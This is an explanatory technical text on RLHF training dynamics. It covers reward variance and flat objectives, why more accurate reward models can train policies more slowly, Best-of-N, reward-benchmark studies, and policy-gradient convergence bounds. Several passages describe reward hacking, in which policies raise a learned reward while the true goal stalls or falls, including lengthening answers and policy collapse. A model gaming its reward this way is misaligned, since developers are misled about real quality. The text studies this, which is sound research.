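To find out how common the problem was in practice, Razin and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text generation datasets. They compared PPO with supervised finetuning on the datasets' reference responses. They used two language models from 2019, GPT-2 for DailyDialog and IMDB and T5-base for the other five datasets. The reward came from a sentiment classifier for IMDB and from standard measures of similarity to a reference text for the other datasets.

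They sampled ten responses from the pretrained model for each of 5,000 random training prompts per dataset, then estimated the mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt. Many prompts in NarrativeQA and ToTTo, and a noticeable number in CommonGen, had both a low mean and a standard deviation near zero. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its likely responses scored about equally badly.

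The table gives the average training reward, followed by the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the absolute change in its mean reward. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and task | Reward before | After PPO | After SFT | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, answering questions about a text | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
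| ToTTo, describing a table | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen, writing a sentence from given words | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IWSLT 2017, translation | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, summarisation | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DailyDialog, dialogue | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB, continuing film reviews | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

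On NarrativeQA, supervised finetuning more than quadrupled the reward, while PPO did not increase it. But PPO did better than supervised finetuning on IWSLT 2017, DailyDialog and IMDB.

A positive correlation alone is weak evidence. IMDB has the highest correlation under both methods, because most of its prompts with a low standard deviation already had a high reward and little room to change. The difference between the two methods' correlations is more informative. It is 0.43 for NarrativeQA, 0.30 for ToTTo, between 0.10 and 0.14 for the next four datasets, and zero for IMDB. The difference does not always rise with the number of flat prompts, since CommonGen had more of them than the other three datasets in the middle group but no larger a difference.

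Razin and colleagues also compared whole datasets by the tenth percentile of the initial reward standard deviation across prompts, leaving out prompts whose mean reward was already above 0.9. The lower this percentile was, the worse PPO did relative to supervised finetuning. The pattern held for other low percentiles and for NLPO, a version of PPO adapted to text generation, but the comparison covered only seven datasets.

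### Experiments with exact gradients

Poor exploration could also explain these results. A language model has so many possible responses that PPO may never sample a good one, in which case its gradient estimates would be poor even if the true gradient were large. Supervised finetuning avoids this problem because it trains on reference responses. The GRUE data are not enough to distinguish poor exploration from a flat objective.

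Razin and colleagues therefore built tasks with so few outputs that they could compute the exact gradient of each input's expected reward. They trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a ResNet18 on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR10, and BERT-mini on STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs whose similarity scores they rounded to six classes.

In the first phase, each input had several labels, five for the image datasets and three for STS-B, and the networks learned to spread their probability roughly evenly over them. In the second phase, one randomly chosen label earned a reward of 1 and all others earned −1. For 90% of the inputs, the rewarded label was one of the first-phase labels, so it started with a probability of roughly a fifth or a third. For the other 10%, it was a new label to which the networks gave almost no probability. On these inputs, nearly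 all the probability was on labels with the same reward, so the reward variance was close to zero.

The second phase lasted 5,000 passes through the data. Policy gradient easily reached a high reward on the inputs with high reward variance, but failed to do so on the others. Supervised finetuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. Policy gradient did worse with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, and changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference.

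In another version, wrong labels on the low-variance inputs earned a reward of 0.5 instead of −1. Training stalled in the same way, as the theory predicts, even though the expected reward now started at 0.5.

These experiments show that training can stall without poor exploration, since the algorithm had the reward of every possible label and still made little progress. They do not show how much of PPO's failure on NarrativeQA came from the flat objective rather than poor exploration, because both problems arise when good responses are rare. If a good response has a probability of 0.0001, it contributes very little to the exact gradient, and most batches of samples will not contain it.

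The random labels also made the tasks unusually favourable to the theory, because a network has to memorise such labels one by one, and learning the label of one image helps little with the next. In a language task, improvement on some prompts might well carry over to those with low reward variance.

### Evidence from larger models

The 2023 experiments used small models and didn't use a reward learned from human preferences, both of which Razin and colleagues listed as limitations. The share of flat prompts they found also reflects the models of the time. Many prompts were flat because the pretrained models didn't attempt the task, which is much less likely with a model that already follows instructions.

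Their 2025 experiments come closer to current RLHF. They took Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after supervised finetuning and trained it with RLOO under each of six reward models, using the same prompts each time. For comparison, they also trained it on those prompts under the ground truth reward, which came from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale. The average initial reward variance ranged from 0.11 to 0.63.

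Across the six reward models, the correlation between initial variance and the increase in the reward used for training was 0.98 after one pass through the prompts. Ranking the models by variance gave the same order as ranking them by this increase. The correlation between initial variance and the increase in ground truth reward was lower, at 0.83, as expected when the learned and ground truth rewards partly disagree.

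This experiment changed only the reward and kept the prompts and the initial policy fixed. That avoids a weakness of the GRUE comparison, in which prompts with low variance may also have been harder in other ways. But the experiment used only six reward models, and the theorem's bound is only 1.8 times as large at the lowest variance as at the highest. It found a strong relationship in a range where the bound changes little, and it did not test variances near zero, where the theorem is most informative.

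Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models, with up to three billion parameters, under four publicly available reward models. Of these, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every initial policy and produced the largest increase in its own score.

A related pattern appears when the model's parameters stay fixed. *p1* (2026) studies the optimisation of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. It separates the variance between sampled responses from the variance between the expected rewards of different system prompts. Across ten questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, reward improved more on questions where the variance between prompts was higher. Optimising on the whole AIME 2024 set did not improve training reward, but optimising on a single question with enough variance between prompts did. Variation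 between sampled responses was not enough, because the search could change only the system prompt.

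## Why a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the ground truth reward. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy does not measure. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still leave the objective almost flat for a particular policy. Razin and colleagues proved two theorems based on this observation in 2025 and tested it on language models, using reward models that differed in both accuracy and variance.

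### Accuracy depends only on the ranking

For one prompt, let D be a distribution over pairs of responses and r_G the ground truth reward. The accuracy of a reward model r is the probability that a pair y, y′ drawn from D satisfies

sign(r(y) − r(y′)) = sign(r_G(y) − r_G(y′)).

The sign is 1, 0 or −1, so a reward model also makes an error if it gives equal scores to two responses that the ground truth scores differently. Accuracy depends only on these signs, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves it unchanged. For example, multiplying every score by 0.001 divides the variance by a million. A strictly increasing function can also push the scores of common responses together while leaving a rare response far above them.

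Standard reward model training does fit the gaps between scores, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns those gaps into probabilities. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted gaps would match how often people choose each response. But accuracy doesn't measure whether a particular reward model has learned sensible gaps.

Accuracy also depends on D. Benchmarks use a fixed set of response pairs, mostly from models other than the one a developer wants to train. Accuracy on these pairs is called *off-policy*, while accuracy on pairs sampled from the policy is called *on-policy*. During RLHF the reward model scores only the policy's own responses, so high off-policy accuracy can be misleading if those responses are very different from the benchmark's.

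### Three responses and two reward models

Suppose a tabular policy is trained on one prompt with no KL penalty. It gives a poor response probability 0.60, a fair one 0.39 and an excellent one 0.01. The ground truth rewards of these responses are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the policy's expected ground truth reward is 0.205.

Reward model A scores the responses 0, 0.01 and 1, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, so it ranks the fair response above the excellent one. If each pair counts equally, B's accuracy is two thirds.

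The tabular formula π(y) · (r(y) − V) gives the gradient for each reward:

| Reward | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | −0.123 | 0.115 | 0.008 |
| A | −0.008 | −0.002 | 0.010 |
| B | −0.237 | 0.236 | 0.001 |

Under gradient flow, the expected ground truth reward grows at a rate equal to the dot product of its gradient and the gradient that training follows. For B, this rate is 0.123 × 0.237 + 0.115 × 0.236 + 0.008 × 0.001, or 0.056. The next table also gives the approximate times the expected ground truth reward takes to reach 0.4 and 0.9, found by solving the gradient flow numerically.

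| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Length of gradient | Initial growth of ground truth reward | Time to reach 0.4 | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.065 | 0.169 | 0.028 | 8 | 750 |
| A | 0.0098 | 0.013 | 0.0009 | 67 | 78 |
| B | 0.236 | 0.334 | 0.056 | 4 | never |

The poor and fair responses make up 99% of the policy's output. A gives them nearly the same score, while B separates them by a full point, so the ground truth reward initially grows about 60 times as fast under B as under A, and twice as fast as when training uses the ground truth itself.

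Rescaling the rewards narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation gives both a variance of 1, yet initial growth is still 12 times as fast under B as under A. Most of A's variance comes from one rare response, which produces a smaller gradient than the same variance between common responses. A's gradient also pushes the fair response down slightly, because A gives it a score of 0.01, below A's average of 0.014.

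B's advantage lasts only while the policy improves by replacing poor responses with fair ones. B gives the fair response its highest score, so training moves all the probability to that response and the expected ground truth reward levels off at 0.5. By time 70, the probability of the excellent response has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%, and A has overtaken B.

This is a mild case of *reward hacking*, in which training keeps raising the learned reward while the ground truth reward stalls or falls. If B had given its top score to the poor response, the ground truth reward would have fallen to zero. The error that causes it would be hard to notice before training, because B's on-policy accuracy is 98%. Fewer than 2% of the pairs of different responses sampled from the initial policy consist of the fair and the excellent one.

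Training on the ground truth takes almost ten times as long as training on A to reach 0.9. It first moves nearly all the probability to the fair response, which leaves the excellent one with about 0.3%, and then takes hundreds of time units to recover. A is by far the slowest of the three rewards at first but the fastest to produce a nearly optimal policy.

### Almost any accuracy allows slow training

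Razin and colleagues' first theorem on this subject assumes a tabular policy trained by gradient flow on n prompts, with rewards between −1 and 1. For one of those prompts, the expected ground truth reward starts at V_G, and the target is to increase it by Δ. There must be a response y⁺ whose ground truth reward is greater than V_G + Δ, since otherwise no policy could reach the target.

Now choose any initial policy, any distribution over response pairs, any number T of at least 1, and two accuracies α and α′. The choice of accuracies is nearly free. Ties in the ground truth can make some values impossible, and a reward model with accuracy α′ must be able to rank y⁺ first. The theorem then guarantees that two reward models exist, r with accuracy α and r′ with accuracy α′, for which the time t to reach the target satisfies

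- under r: t ≥ 2n · (1 − e^(−Δ/2)) · T;
- under r′: t ≤ 4n/(1 − ρ)⁴ · (1/π(y⁺) − 1/ρ), if the KL coefficient λ is small enough.

Here π(y⁺) is the initial probability of y⁺, and ρ = (V_G + Δ + 1)/(r_G(y⁺) + 1). Once y⁺ has probability ρ, the policy has reached the target even if every other response has a reward of −1.

T appears only in the bound for r, so training under r can be arbitrarily slow while the bound for r′ stays the same. This holds even if r is perfectly accurate and r′ is almost always wrong. In the extreme case, r′ correctly ranks only pairs that contain y⁺. With 1,000 responses and all pairs weighted equally, its accuracy is at most 0.2%.

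The proof constructs both reward models. For r, it puts all scores between 0 and 1/T, ordered to give accuracy α. The variance is then at most 1/T², so the lower bound on training time for tabular policies implies that training with r is slow. For r′, it gives y⁺ a score of 1 and every other response a positive score below π(y⁺). The initial expected reward is then above π(y⁺), so every response except y⁺ scores below average from the start. The probability of y⁺ grows at a rate at least proportional to its square, which leads to a training time of order 1/π(y⁺).

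The reward model r in the proof trains the policy slowly only because its scores are tiny, and multiplying them by T would fix this. But Razin and colleagues point out that r could instead give a high score to a response that the initial policy rarely produces, and nearly equal scores to the rest. Reward model A has this form. Its scores already span the whole range from 0 to 1, so stretching the range would not help.

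The guarantee for r′ is also loose. Suppose V_G is 0, Δ is 0.25, and y⁺ has ground truth reward 1 and initial probability 0.1. The upper bound for r′ is then about 1,700n. To guarantee that r is slower than this, T must exceed about 7,200, which restricts r's scores to a range of less than 0.00014. The condition on λ is also strict. If the least likely response has probability one in a million, λ must be below about 0.00001, whereas the experiments with language models used 0.05.

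The theorem proves that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast training goes, because at almost every accuracy level there is one reward model that trains the policy slowly and another that trains it quickly. It doesn't show that accuracy is undesirable or how often real reward models resemble r, and it covers only tabular policies with exact gradients.

### The better reward model can depend on the starting policy

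A second theorem uses the same setting but compares starting policies. It takes two responses, y₁ and y₂, each good enough to reach the target. Reward model r₁ gives y₁ a score of 1 and every other response −1, while r₂ does the same for y₂.

Consider a policy that produces y₁ with probability at least c and y₂ with probability at most 1/T². Training under r₁ takes at most

2n/(1 − ρ)³ · (1/c − 1/ρ),

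again if λ is small enough. Under r₂, nearly every response the policy produces scores −1. The reward variance is at most 8/T², and training takes at least (n/√2) · (1 − e^(−Δ/2)) · T. If another policy has the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ the other way round, r₂ becomes the fast reward model and r₁ the slow one.

The theorem requires all these starting policies to have the same expected ground truth reward, so the reversal cannot come from one policy being better. For example, two language models might solve equally many mathematics problems, one with short algebraic answers and the other with long numerical ones. A reward model that rewards only good algebraic answers could train the first model quickly but give the second almost nothing to learn from, so no single ranking of reward models would be right for both.

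The theorem is again an existence result for tabular policies. Its reward models each give credit to only one response, whereas a learned reward model will usually give some credit to many kinds of good answer.

### Six reward models with known accuracy

The six reward models that Razin and colleagues used to train Pythia-2.8B also differed in accuracy. To measure it, the researchers used ArmoRM as a stand-in for the ground truth and relabelled UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with response pairs, with it. They trained reward models on 80% of the roughly 41,000 training examples and trained the policy on the prompts from the remaining 8,284.

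Five of the six reward models differed only in their training data. For 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, the researchers replaced the pairs from UltraFeedback with pairs sampled from the initial policy. They built the sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This kept every ranking correct but nearly erased the differences in score between responses to those prompts.

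| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These variances depend on how the researchers normalised the rewards. They divided each reward model's rewards by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts, which made the total variance 1. The reward variance in the table is roughly the share of this total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that share is about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which give a policy no reason to prefer one response to a prompt over another.

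Training with the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the learned reward models even raised ArmoRM's score, the measure of success, more than training with ArmoRM itself. Reward model B has the same early advantage over the ground truth in the three-response example.

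With longer training, up to six epochs (three full passes through the prompts), the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The ranking of reward models therefore depends on when training stops. Razin and colleagues defend the early comparison because developers commonly train for only a few epochs. Accurate reward models also let the policy reach a given ground truth reward while moving less far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

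### How strong the correlations are

After one epoch, the increase in ground truth reward had a correlation of −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. Its correlation with reward variance was 0.83, and its highest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of reward variance and the two kinds of accuracy.

The negative correlations come largely from the artificial sixth reward model, which combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance, so they do not show that accuracy does harm. The other five models do little to separate the effects of accuracy and variance, because ranking them by variance gives the same order as ranking them by on-policy accuracy. The artificial model's low variance is also unusual because it comes from shrinking the rewards on half of the prompts, which is close to removing those prompts from training. Razin and colleagues note that other collections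 of reward models can give a different relationship.

Further experiments with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, gave weaker results for the ground truth reward. The table shows Pearson correlations across six reward models after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance and reward used for training | Variance and ground truth reward | On-policy accuracy and ground truth reward | Average of variance and accuracy, and ground truth reward |
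|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance remained a good guide to how fast the policy raised the reward it was training on, which is the theory's more direct prediction. It was a much poorer guide to the ground truth reward. With only six reward models, even a rank correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance, so the differences between the last three columns are individually weak evidence.

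In the last row, the researchers divided each model's reward by the square root of its average variance within prompts. All six reward models then had the same average variance during training, so the lower bound on training time no longer distinguished them. Yet the variance measured under the original normalisation still predicted the increase in the training reward. Something correlated with variance must therefore have contributed, perhaps how the variance was spread over prompts and responses.

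The simulated ground truth is a further limitation. ArmoRM labels its pairs consistently and scores every response, while human labels are noisy and the score behind them is unknown. The experiments therefore show how reward models behave when the target is known, and such a target may be easier to learn than human preferences. The general pattern held when another reward model replaced ArmoRM, but that model also only approximates human judgement.

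### Public reward models on different policies

In the experiments with four public reward models, Razin and colleagues trained each of six initial policies for two epochs with RLOO, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. The first row of the table gives each reward model's RewardBench score, which measures accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. The other rows give the mean increase in ground truth reward over three runs.

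| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
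| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changed with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for the finetuned Llama-3.2-1B but came last for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Still, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score gave the largest increase for four of the six policies, although its lead on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was smaller than the variation between runs.

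The reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, and its own score rose fastest. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and the ground truth reward usually rose least when policies were trained with it. These results show the risk of choosing a reward model by variance alone.

The experiments offer less support for the mechanism in the second theorem, where changing the policy reverses which reward model has the higher variance. The four reward models had the same order by variance for all four SFT policies, and only the middle two swapped places for the instruction-tuned policies. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest increase. Something other than variance must explain most of the changes in which reward model was best.

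The results also depended on the algorithm. When the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the finetuned Llama-3.2-1B, and all four reward models gave similar results. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B was now clearly the best, at 0.131, and the model with the highest RewardBench score came last, at 0.067.

### Why perfect accuracy is always optimal for Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It does not follow a gradient, so a flat objective cannot slow it down. If the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, the response it scores highest is also the best of the N under the ground truth reward. Because this holds for every draw, no other way of choosing among the same candidates can achieve a higher average ground truth reward. Razin and colleagues therefore conclude that a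 perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N sampling with any policy and any N.

In the three-response example, A's small gap between poor and fair responses doesn't matter for Best-of-N. With four samples, the expected ground truth reward is 0.455 under A and 0.440 under B. With 60 samples, it is 0.73 under A and 0.50 under B, because selecting with B discards the excellent response whenever a fair one is available. B could be the better choice for a policy gradient method with a limited training budget, but it is never the better choice for Best-of-N.

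The result covers only perfect accuracy. It doesn't imply that a reward model with 90% accuracy always beats one with 80%, because some errors matter more than others. Ranking two bad responses in the wrong order does no harm if a good one is among the candidates, but misranking the two best candidates changes the response the user receives.

### Whether benchmark scores predict RLHF results

Researchers had doubts about accuracy as a measure of reward model quality before the theorems appeared. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that higher accuracy generally went with better policies, but that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of very different quality. It also found that accuracy predicted Best-of-N results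 better than PPO results. The Best-of-N theorem offers one explanation, since Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores while PPO also responds to their spacing.

The later benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025), which compared 113 reward models, found a similar contrast between Best-of-N sampling and RLHF. Its scores strongly predicted how well the reward models performed in Best-of-N sampling, but in RLHF it was also important whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. This agrees with the view that one cannot evaluate a reward model for RLHF without considering the policy, although a shared family could matter for reasons unrelated to reward variance.

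The evidence is less consistent for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how well three benchmarks ranked reward models for users with individual tastes. Its own benchmark did best, but its rank correlation with actual performance was 0.26 for Best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations are low, and the slightly higher one for PPO reverses the usual pattern.

Several recent studies describe reward models that look equally good until a policy trains on them:

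- *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of only returning a number. They had similar scores on three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving under one of them but collapsed under the other, across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.
- In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a standard Bradley–Terry reward model and two alternatives performed similarly in Best-of-N. Under PPO, the policies trained with the two alternatives soon got worse.
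- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but that a higher score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses. A reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged the policy to write longer and longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept the length much more stable.

These cases support the claim that accuracy on a benchmark is not enough, but they are mostly cases of reward hacking. In the *R-Align* experiment, the training reward rose steadily under both reward models, so a flat objective cannot explain why one policy collapsed. A benchmark can therefore miss a reward model that gives the policy too weak a gradient to improve, and also one that gives a strong gradient towards responses people would not want. Measuring reward variance helps to detect only the weak gradient.

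### Which ranking errors matter

Accuracy weights every misranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies errors by their effect on policy gradient training. Its theory covers a softmax linear policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

Some reward model errors are harmless because the misscored response doesn't gain probability. If a response scores below the initial expected reward, its own contribution to its logit is negative throughout training. Its probability can still rise if its features closely resemble those of high-scoring responses, but otherwise it makes little difference whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. The exception is the response that is actually best, because the policy never learns it if its score is too low.

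Errors on very rare responses can also be harmless. Shang and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only on such responses lead to nearly the same policy for a limited time. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, and an error on an initially rare response can eventually have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the features have length at most 1 and the rewards differ by at most 1. To keep the total variation distance between the two policies below 0.01 until time 1, the affected responses must have a total initial probability below one in a million. For time 5, the limit is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

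A reward model's error does harm when a bad response scores higher than the best one, because this encourages reward hacking. A smaller overestimate can also slow training. If the policy often produces a bad response that scores above average, it may first move towards that response and stay there for a long time, even though the best response scores higher.

The same effect makes some errors helpful. Shang and colleagues consider one best response, one mediocre response with a reward above the initial average, and any number of bad ones, all with separate features. They compare training on the ground truth with training on a reward that differs only in giving the mediocre response the lowest possible score. If the best response is rare enough initially, training on the ground truth takes longer to produce a nearly optimal policy, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. Reward model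 A is a small-scale example. It scores the fair response far too low, which slows early progress but prevents the long stall that occurs under the ground truth.

The delay also depends on the responses' features. If the best and mediocre responses have similar features, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other, so the mediocre response need not slow training. If their features point in opposing directions, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best response.

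Shang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with verifiable rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, the policy sometimes learned only that constraint under partial credit but learned both under the stricter reward. For other pairs of constraints, training succeeded with partial credit and failed without it. Partial credit can draw a policy towards partly correct answers, but it can also provide the only differences in reward when the policy rarely produces fully correct ones.

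The classification also suggests a better accuracy score, *harm-aware accuracy*, which ignores a ranking error if all the dispreferred responses score below the policy's current expected reward. Such responses are unlikely to gain probability. Computing the score requires samples from the policy, so the same reward model can have different scores for different policies.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models under each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination and ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in ground truth reward better than standard accuracy did. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently improve the predictions. The rank correlation with the increase in reward was still below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and it was negative in some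 settings.

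## Whether policy gradient reaches the best policy: convergence rates, plateaus and local maxima

In the three-response example, training on the ground truth stalled at the fair response for hundreds of units of time before it reached the excellent one. Policy gradient can also stall for far longer, or permanently, in a flat region, at a corner or at a local maximum.

The reward curve is nearly horizontal in each of three situations. In a *flat region*, the likely responses all earn about the same reward, so the gradient is tiny, though it still points uphill. A *corner* is a policy that gives nearly all its probability to one response. (The policies over three responses form a triangle, with the deterministic ones at its corners.) Near the corner for a mediocre response, the reward can plateau for a long time, and the best response may even lose probability during the plateau. Longer training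 helps in both cases, but not at a *local maximum* below the best policy, where no small change to the parameters raises the expected reward.

### A floor under the gradient

The bounds on the gradient so far have been ceilings, which can show that training is slow. A proof that training succeeds needs a floor, so that the gradient cannot vanish while the policy is still poor. A *Łojasiewicz inequality* supplies one by bounding the distance from the best value by a constant times a power of the gradient's size. In their 2020 paper on convergence rates, Mei and colleagues prove such an inequality for a tabular policy, one prompt and a single best response y*:

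‖∇V‖ ≥ π(y*) · (V* − V), where V* = r(y*).

The inequality holds because the gradient is at least as long as any of its components, and the component for y* is π(y*) · (r(y*) − V). Mei and colleagues call it *non-uniform* because the factor π(y*) depends on the current policy and no fixed constant could replace it. The earlier policy with probabilities of 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5 and rewards of 1, 0 and 0 has a gradient of length 0.0024, close to the lower bound of 0.0020.

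A convergence rate follows in a few steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the curvature of V is at most 5/2, so a step of size 2/5 raises V by at least ‖∇V‖²/5. Let δ(t) be the gap V* − V at step t, and let c be the lowest probability that y* has at any point in training. Then

δ(t+1) ≤ δ(t) − (c²/5) · δ(t)².

It follows that 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 at every step, and therefore

δ(t) ≤ 5 / (c² · t).

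This is the O(1/t) rate. Ten times as many steps reduce the guaranteed gap to a tenth.

The bound is only useful if c is above zero. To show that it is, Mei and colleagues rely on *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), in which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved that exact policy gradient with a tabular softmax converges to the best expected reward as the number of steps goes to infinity. The probability of y* then tends to 1 and is never zero during training, so it has a positive minimum, but the argument doesn't show how large that minimum is. Training also never exactly reaches the best policy, because a deterministic policy needs infinite logits.

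Plain policy gradient cannot converge faster than 1/t. With a learning rate of at most 1, the gap in expected reward between the learned policy and the best policy is at least Δ²/(6t) for large enough t, where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best responses. Entropy and KL penalties allow exponentially fast convergence, but to a policy other than the best one.

### Convergence in the limit and a finite budget

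If training starts with equal probabilities for K responses, the probability of the best response never falls below 1/K, and the bound becomes 5K²/t. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion possible two-token responses, so the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only after about 10²² steps.

The bound can be very pessimistic. In the two-response example with an initial success probability of 0.0001, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.5 after a billion steps, while the exact solution reaches that gap in about 12,500. With three or more responses, though, c can be much smaller than the best response's initial probability, because that probability can fall.

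Mei and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From initial probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, exact policy gradient is close to the optimum after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 steps. The expected reward is then 0.149 at the start, so its derivative is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 with respect to the best response's logit and 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038 with respect to the second-best's. The second-best response gains nearly all the probability, which puts the policy near a corner of the probability simplex, where the gradient is small.

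The worst response keeps the policy there. While it has some probability, it pulls the expected reward below 0.9, so the second-best response has a higher reward than average and its logit keeps rising. Near the corner, the best response's logit rises faster than the second-best's only once the best response is at least four times as likely as the worst. In general, the required ratio is (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)), which grows as the two best rewards get closer.

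In their paper on the softmax gravity well, Mei and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any learning rate up to 1, there are initial policies from which exact policy gradient cannot leave a suboptimal corner before time

C / (Δ · π(y*)),

where π(y*) is the initial probability of the best response and C is a positive constant. They also ran 20 simulations with six responses, random rewards and random initial policies. After 30,000 steps, some of the policies gave the best response a probability of at least 0.99 while others were still stuck, and the stuck runs needed many orders of magnitude more steps.

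The theorem of convergence in the limit holds for every one of these runs, but it is almost no help in deciding how long to train. Someone who stopped the slow three-response run after 5,000 steps would lose little reward, but they would have a policy worth about 0.9 and no sign that a better one existed. The bound grows as Δ shrinks, so the longest plateaus can be those with the least reward left to gain. But a rare best response also lengthens the plateau, even when its reward is much higher than the others'.

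### Chains of decisions

The delays can be far worse when a policy makes several decisions in a row. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, study a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and chooses an action in each. Rewards shrink by a discount factor γ per step, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. They construct a process with |S| states and at most three actions in each, where exact policy gradient with learning rate η needs at least

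(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring the average gap down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and γ is above 0.96. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and training starts from every state equally often, so neither a bad initial policy nor poor coverage of the states causes the delay.

The construction arranges the important states in a chain. Learning the right action in one state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, the state four places later 5.6 million, and the state six places later 13 billion.

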